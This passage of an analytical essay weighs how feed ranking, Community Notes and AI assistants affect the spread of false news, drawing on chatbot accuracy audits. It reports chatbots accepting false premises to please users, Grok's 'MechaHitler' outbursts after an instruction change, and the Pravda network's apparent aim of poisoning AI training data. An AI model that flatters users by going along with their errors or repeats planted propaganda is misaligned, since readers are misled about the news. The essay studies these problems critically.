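A company that ranks posts by accuracy has to decide what is true or choose someone else to decide. Either way, it can quietly bury claims it dislikes. Bridging avoids this by leaving the judgement to people who disagree with each other, but as the dog story shows, they may be judging something other than accuracy.

Another answer is to let users choose how their feeds rank posts. Meta already lets people adjust how strongly it demotes low-quality or problematic content, according to its *Ranking and content*. In 2025, Musk promised that before the end of that year users would be able to adjust their X feed by asking Grok, Social Media Today reported. In June 2026, Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* showed a prototype with the sample request "More funny content, less politics".

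People may want a different feed from the one their clicks suggest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes research in which the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with users' stated values. But people who spread the most falsehoods are probably the least likely to request an accurate feed. If 10 percent of users chose one and it halved the number of false posts they saw, total exposure to false posts would fall by 5 percent, or less if those users had seen fewer than average to begin with.

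### Mistakes nobody sees

Even small error rates affect many posts in a feed. Suppose that 10 million posts a day make checkable claims and 5 percent of them are false. A model that catches 90 percent of the false posts and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones would demote 450,000 false posts and 950,000 true ones, so about two thirds of the demoted posts would be true. Those error rates are realistic, given how recent chatbots did on political headlines in the experiment by He and colleagues. If the model wrongly flagged only 1 percent of true posts, about 17 percent of the demoted posts would be true.

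Readers can check the links in a Community Note, but they can't dispute a demotion they don't know about. A platform could reduce the harm by lowering scores gradually instead of hiding posts, and by telling authors when their posts are demoted. X took a step towards telling authors in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, describes a tool that lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month check whether X has applied labels to their account or posts.

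Published code also helps outsiders look for bias. Researchers had criticised an earlier release as too incomplete for this. John Thickstun of Cornell University called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added the weights, and X's Keith Coleman said people could run some of the systems themselves. If X published an accuracy model in the same way, auditors could test it on true and false posts from both parties and compare its mistakes.

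The disadvantage is that someone writing a false post could also run the accuracy model, and keep rewording the post until it got a good score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned of a similar problem after the 2023 release, that people could use published weights to game the ranking.

### When nobody knows yet

In the first hours after an attack, a model may have nothing to check a claim against. If it demoted all unverified claims, it would demote genuine witness accounts along with hoaxes. That rule might have demoted the authentic footage of the school strike in Minab. If the model gave all unverified claims the same neutral score, engagement would again determine their order.

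A platform could also slow the spread of all posts about the event for a few hours. By itself, this would treat true and false claims alike, but more of the reposting would happen after corrections arrive, much as it would if notes were approved sooner. Urgent true warnings would also spread more slowly, so exceptions for emergency services would be important.

### Would people use the feed less?

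Companies have little reason to adopt a ranking system that drives users away. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's existing feed therefore did not maximize engagement, and the company might be able to make some changes without losing any.

However, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds overall, mainly when they received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones from accounts they followed. An accuracy score could avoid the second problem by only reordering posts that would have appeared anyway, though it might still push down rumours shared by friends.

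## Do the assistants now in use strengthen or weaken the link?

People who ask an assistant about the news bypass the social media feed. In early 2026 the journalist Dylan Matthews and the philosopher Dan Williams argued that this could repair some of the damage social media has done to public debate.

Matthews begins *Pro-social media* with a shooting in Minneapolis, where an immigration agent killed Renee Good in her car. The investor Paul Graham then commented on X and angered many people on the political right. Some of them asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok answered that she had not. According to Matthews, the other leading assistants gave much the same answer.

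Matthews calls assistants a converging medium, one that brings people's views of reality closer together. A feed shows each user something different, while an assistant behaves much the same way for everyone until they add their own context. Matthews compares assistants to American television in the mid-1960s, when 90 percent of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts.

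Williams's essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, gives reasons to expect convergence on the truth in particular. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* credits Williams with the word "technocratising", for technology that shifts influence back towards experts. The argument has four steps:

1. Assistants draw on expert sources and evidence.
2. Companies make money by selling useful, reliable answers, and false ones expose them to legal and reputational risk.
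3. Assistants answer each person's questions patiently and politely, so people listen.
4. Opinion therefore moves towards expert consensus.

According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on personal experience with assistants. The debunking experiments support the third step, at least for people who agree to have the conversation. The other steps need separate evidence. Even if all four steps hold, people would still have to act on the answers when deciding what to share.

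### Do assistants agree with one another?

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested part of the argument in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, using survey data on Americans' political views. He found that all the assistants tested nudged people away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The assistants almost never agreed with conspiracy claims about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. People who post on social media believe these claims more often than the general population does.

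James Rosen-Birch objects in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch's "people" were language models playing users. Burn-Murdoch also assumed that a user's final opinion was 80 percent their original view and 20 percent the assistant's. The weight affects only the size of the shift. On a scale from 0 to 100, a user at 90 who hears an answer at 50 ends up at 82 with that weight, and at 88 if the assistant counts for 5 percent. The objection to simulated users is more serious, because real people might not change their views at all. Neither assumption affects what the assistants said about conspiracy theories.

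Chatbots that agree on broad questions can still differ in detail. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that chatbots answering the same questions relied on noticeably different sources. Answers can also vary by language. Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

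Different assistants can also give the same wrong answer. Before Full Fact published its check of an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, Grok, ChatGPT and two Gemini models all said the picture was real.

### How accurate are answers about the news?

Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in same-day BBC stories. Four got more than 90 percent right, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 percent. GPT-5 got 85.0 percent. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on average, so the main figures overstate how well the chatbots would do with ordinary questions.

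More than 70 percent of the errors happened because a chatbot found the wrong source or no useful one. When it found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One BBC Hindi story said that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English reports that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent.

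This supports Williams's first step, but a good source helps only if it addresses the particular claim. When the Stanford Cyber Policy Center tested chatbots on PolitiFact claims, nearly 99 percent of the sources the chatbots cited were generally credible, yet the chatbots still struggled to check claims without selected evidence.

Other audits start from falsehoods already in circulation. NewsGuard's figure of more than 28 percent for January 2026 comes from only ten false claims, and the prompts don't all represent ordinary use. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, besides neutral questions, the audit includes prompts that imitate users who assume the claim is true and users who want help spreading it. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10 percent of neutral questions, 25 percent of leading ones and 50 percent of malicious ones. Its average failure rate is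 28 percent, but someone who asks whether the claim is true gets a bad answer only 10 percent of the time.

NewsGuard defends its mix of prompts because people use chatbots in all three ways. That justifies testing malicious prompts, but the results from those prompts are evidence about the supply of falsehoods, not about what a curious reader learns. NewsGuard also sells reliability ratings of news sources, so it benefits if AI companies think their chatbots need better sources. It repeated the audit in May 2026, but its public summary gives no failure rate.

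Huo's July test with NewsGuard was closer to ordinary use. The six most popular chatbots in the United States each answered one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false narratives. They debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Partly correct answers counted as failures. Meta AI, for instance, wrongly attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and that the questions were rare.

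Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have used a search engine, so comparing the two is probably more useful than the chatbots' failure rate. Chatbots left fewer false narratives completely unchallenged than search results did. However, users often see AI summaries above those results without choosing to ask an AI, and the summaries were weaker than the chatbots. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the narratives most of the time.

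Full Fact asked chatbots about claims it was investigating, just before it published its articles. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 32 of them about pictures or videos. It did not report how many answers it collected, so the error rate can't be calculated. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test.

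Both companies make a reasonable point about ordinary use. But Google retested after Full Fact had contacted it, when its chatbot could have found the published fact-checks. Several chatbots in Full Fact's test also gave corrected answers once an article appeared. For a claim that is spreading, the answers chatbots give before such articles appear matter more.

Developers have released newer models since all these tests, so current assistants may do better.

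### Going along with the user's mistake

An assistant that flatters users may accept whatever they already believe. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots accept false premises by changing one detail in questions about real events. One BBC story reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53 percent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. A chatbot that answered "53 percent" had accepted the false premise.

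| | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when a detail was false | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 17 percent expected from guessing. Grok often found the right facts without noticing the false detail in the question, while Claude often noticed the false detail but still chose the wrong answer.

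Each model answered 100 English questions written to mislead, so the results don't show how often real users get bad answers. Some of the errors would also do little harm. In the Project 2025 example, the user would be wrong about who did the counting but right about the number.

The chatbots did better with a more prominent falsehood. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Huo and NewsGuard asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise. Results still vary by product. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* describes an April audit in which Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, handled neutral questions about the Iran war much better than leading or malicious ones.

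Flattery about opinions may take longer to develop, and audits based on single questions cannot show what happens over months of conversation. Matthews considers such flattery the strongest reason to doubt the converging effect, but suspects that it leads to delusions only in a minority of users, after they have given the assistant a lot of context. The prospect of paying damages may push companies to reduce flattery. Rosen-Birch thinks it could prevent convergence altogether and accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring it. But Burn-Murdoch reports that the moderating effect remained when assistants knew a user's politics, although the users were simulated.

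On the evidence so far, assistants probably make beliefs more accurate when people ask a neutral question about a claim that reliable outlets have covered. They are less dependable when the user has a detail wrong or the news is an hour old. No one appears to have measured the net effect on a whole population's beliefs. Researchers could measure it by giving some people access to an assistant for several months, then comparing their knowledge of the news with a control group's.

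### Do companies profit from being right?

Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes Williams's argument that selling "expert-level intelligence" conflicts with giving partisan or misleading answers. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) also treats this incentive as an important difference from social media, where companies earn money from attention.

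But users have to notice accuracy before they can reward it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, yet GPT-5 was the least accurate of the leading models in Suzgun and colleagues' test. People choose an assistant for many reasons besides news, so a company can apparently do very well without its assistant being the best at news.

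Companies may also find that users prefer a wrong answer to none. In August 2024, chatbots repeated 18 percent of the false claims in NewsGuard's audit and failed to debunk 49 percent, mostly because they declined to answer. A year later they answered every prompt and debunked more of the claims, but they also repeated the false claim 35 percent of the time.

Bad publicity seems to get individual mistakes fixed. After Huo shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. The risk of bad publicity gives companies a reason to correct falsehoods that journalists ask about, but less reason to correct those nobody reports.

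### Who can change the answers?

If millions of people rely on a few assistants, whoever controls an assistant can influence all its users at once. Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025 were one conspicuous example. In another, that July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" soon after xAI changed its instructions to make it less politically correct.

Matthews replies that even an assistant trained by Elon Musk's company doesn't simply repeat Musk's politics, as its answers about Renee Good show. This suggests that an owner can't easily override what a model learned about the world from its training data, but smaller changes may still be possible. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok leaned further right than the other assistants, though the result doesn't show whether anyone at xAI intended this.

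Roper objects that society would be replacing media owners with AI owners, who have less interest in holding power to account. Assistants also differ in which sources they cite. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude in none. The researchers think this partly reflects which companies respect the BBC's restrictions on automated access, so a legal dispute can determine whose reporting reaches users.

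Governments can influence answers without owning an assistant. The study in *Nature* suggests that China's control of its media has affected what models say in Chinese, and it found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. In September, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). In Huo's test, though, AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

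Expert consensus can also be wrong without anyone manipulating it. Williams accepts this and warns that less diversity of opinion could be dangerous. Matthews recalls that CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses. An assistant that follows the consensus will help most true claims spread, but it may hold back one that experts have not yet accepted.

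### Do private answers change what people share?

More people now use assistants, but few use them mainly for news. In the nine-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 38 percent of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 percent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). This figure includes questions about recipes and homework. About 10 percent of Americans use chatbots for news at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

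Others come across AI answers without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20 percent of respondents in the nine countries had seen a bulleted AI news summary in the previous week.

About half of the Americans who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. These figures don't show whether the information they doubted was actually wrong, so their suspicion could be healthy or misplaced.

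None of these surveys establishes how often people check a claim with an assistant before sharing it, and the effect on spread depends heavily on that number. Suppose 10 percent of the people who would share a false claim check it first, the assistant debunks it three quarters of the time, and half of those told it is false don't share it. Sharing then falls by 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 3.75 percent. In the cascade example, this lowers the average number of further shares each share leads to from 0.9 to about 0.87, and the average total from 10 shares to about 7.5.

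| | Average total for the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 10 shares |
| 1 percent check | 9.7 shares |
| 10 percent check | 7.5 shares |
| 10 percent check, and failed debunkings make people half again as likely to share | 8.2 shares |

The people who share the most false claims may be the least likely to check them, which would make the real effect smaller. Someone can also ask a leading question to get a quotable answer, then post it as proof. NewsGuard gives this as one reason for testing leading prompts.

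Assistants could also affect spread by taking time away from feeds, because people who scroll less see fewer rumours and have fewer chances to repost them. But Matthews describes assistants as a kind of "super-Google", which suggests that they mainly replace search. News executives seem to expect this too. In a 2026 survey cited by Suzgun and colleagues, executives predicted that search traffic from Google to publishers would fall by about 43 percent over three years. If people search less but scroll as much as before, they may get better answers to their own questions while seeing the same false posts.

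There is good reason to think assistants could reduce the sharing of false claims, but no direct evidence that they do. An assistant company and a platform could test this by inviting a random group of volunteers to check posts with the assistant before sharing them, then comparing their later reposts with those of other volunteers.

### Cheaper falsehoods

The models behind assistants also help people produce false text, images and video. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which collects material from state-backed influence campaigns, describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated the country's military strength. It also describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 66 per site every day.

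Even if few people read those articles, chatbots can find them. Some researchers suspect that Pravda's purpose is to contaminate AI training data and answers. Morgan Wack told Huo that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing fact-checks can make the tools more accurate. Wack and other researchers found that models did much better when their training data included them.

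A larger supply of falsehoods doesn't by itself weaken the link between accuracy and spread, because each false claim might spread no further than before. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, argues that fears about AI probably exceed its real effects. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that most people will go on consuming little political news however much AI produces.

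The link between accuracy and spread weakens if fakes become harder to recognise, because readers lose one of the few signs of accuracy they can see for themselves. Genuine pictures lose credibility too. When Full Fact asked about real footage of a 2020 market fire, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly labelled it AI-generated, and it made the same mistake after the fact-check was published.

AI could also increase the number of misleading posts faster than volunteers can approve notes on them. If 28 percent of misleading posts carried AI-written notes, Community Notes would cut total reposts of such posts by about 5.6 percent, on the earlier assumptions. If AI doubled the number of misleading posts but volunteers could approve only as many notes as before, 14 percent of the posts would carry notes and the reduction would fall to 2.8 percent.

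AI has clearly made falsehoods easier to produce. It is much less certain how many more of them people see as a result, and no one appears to have weighed that increase against the false posts that AI helps to correct. Counting AI-generated posts would not settle this, because many are harmless. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, but that figure does not show whether the articles were true.
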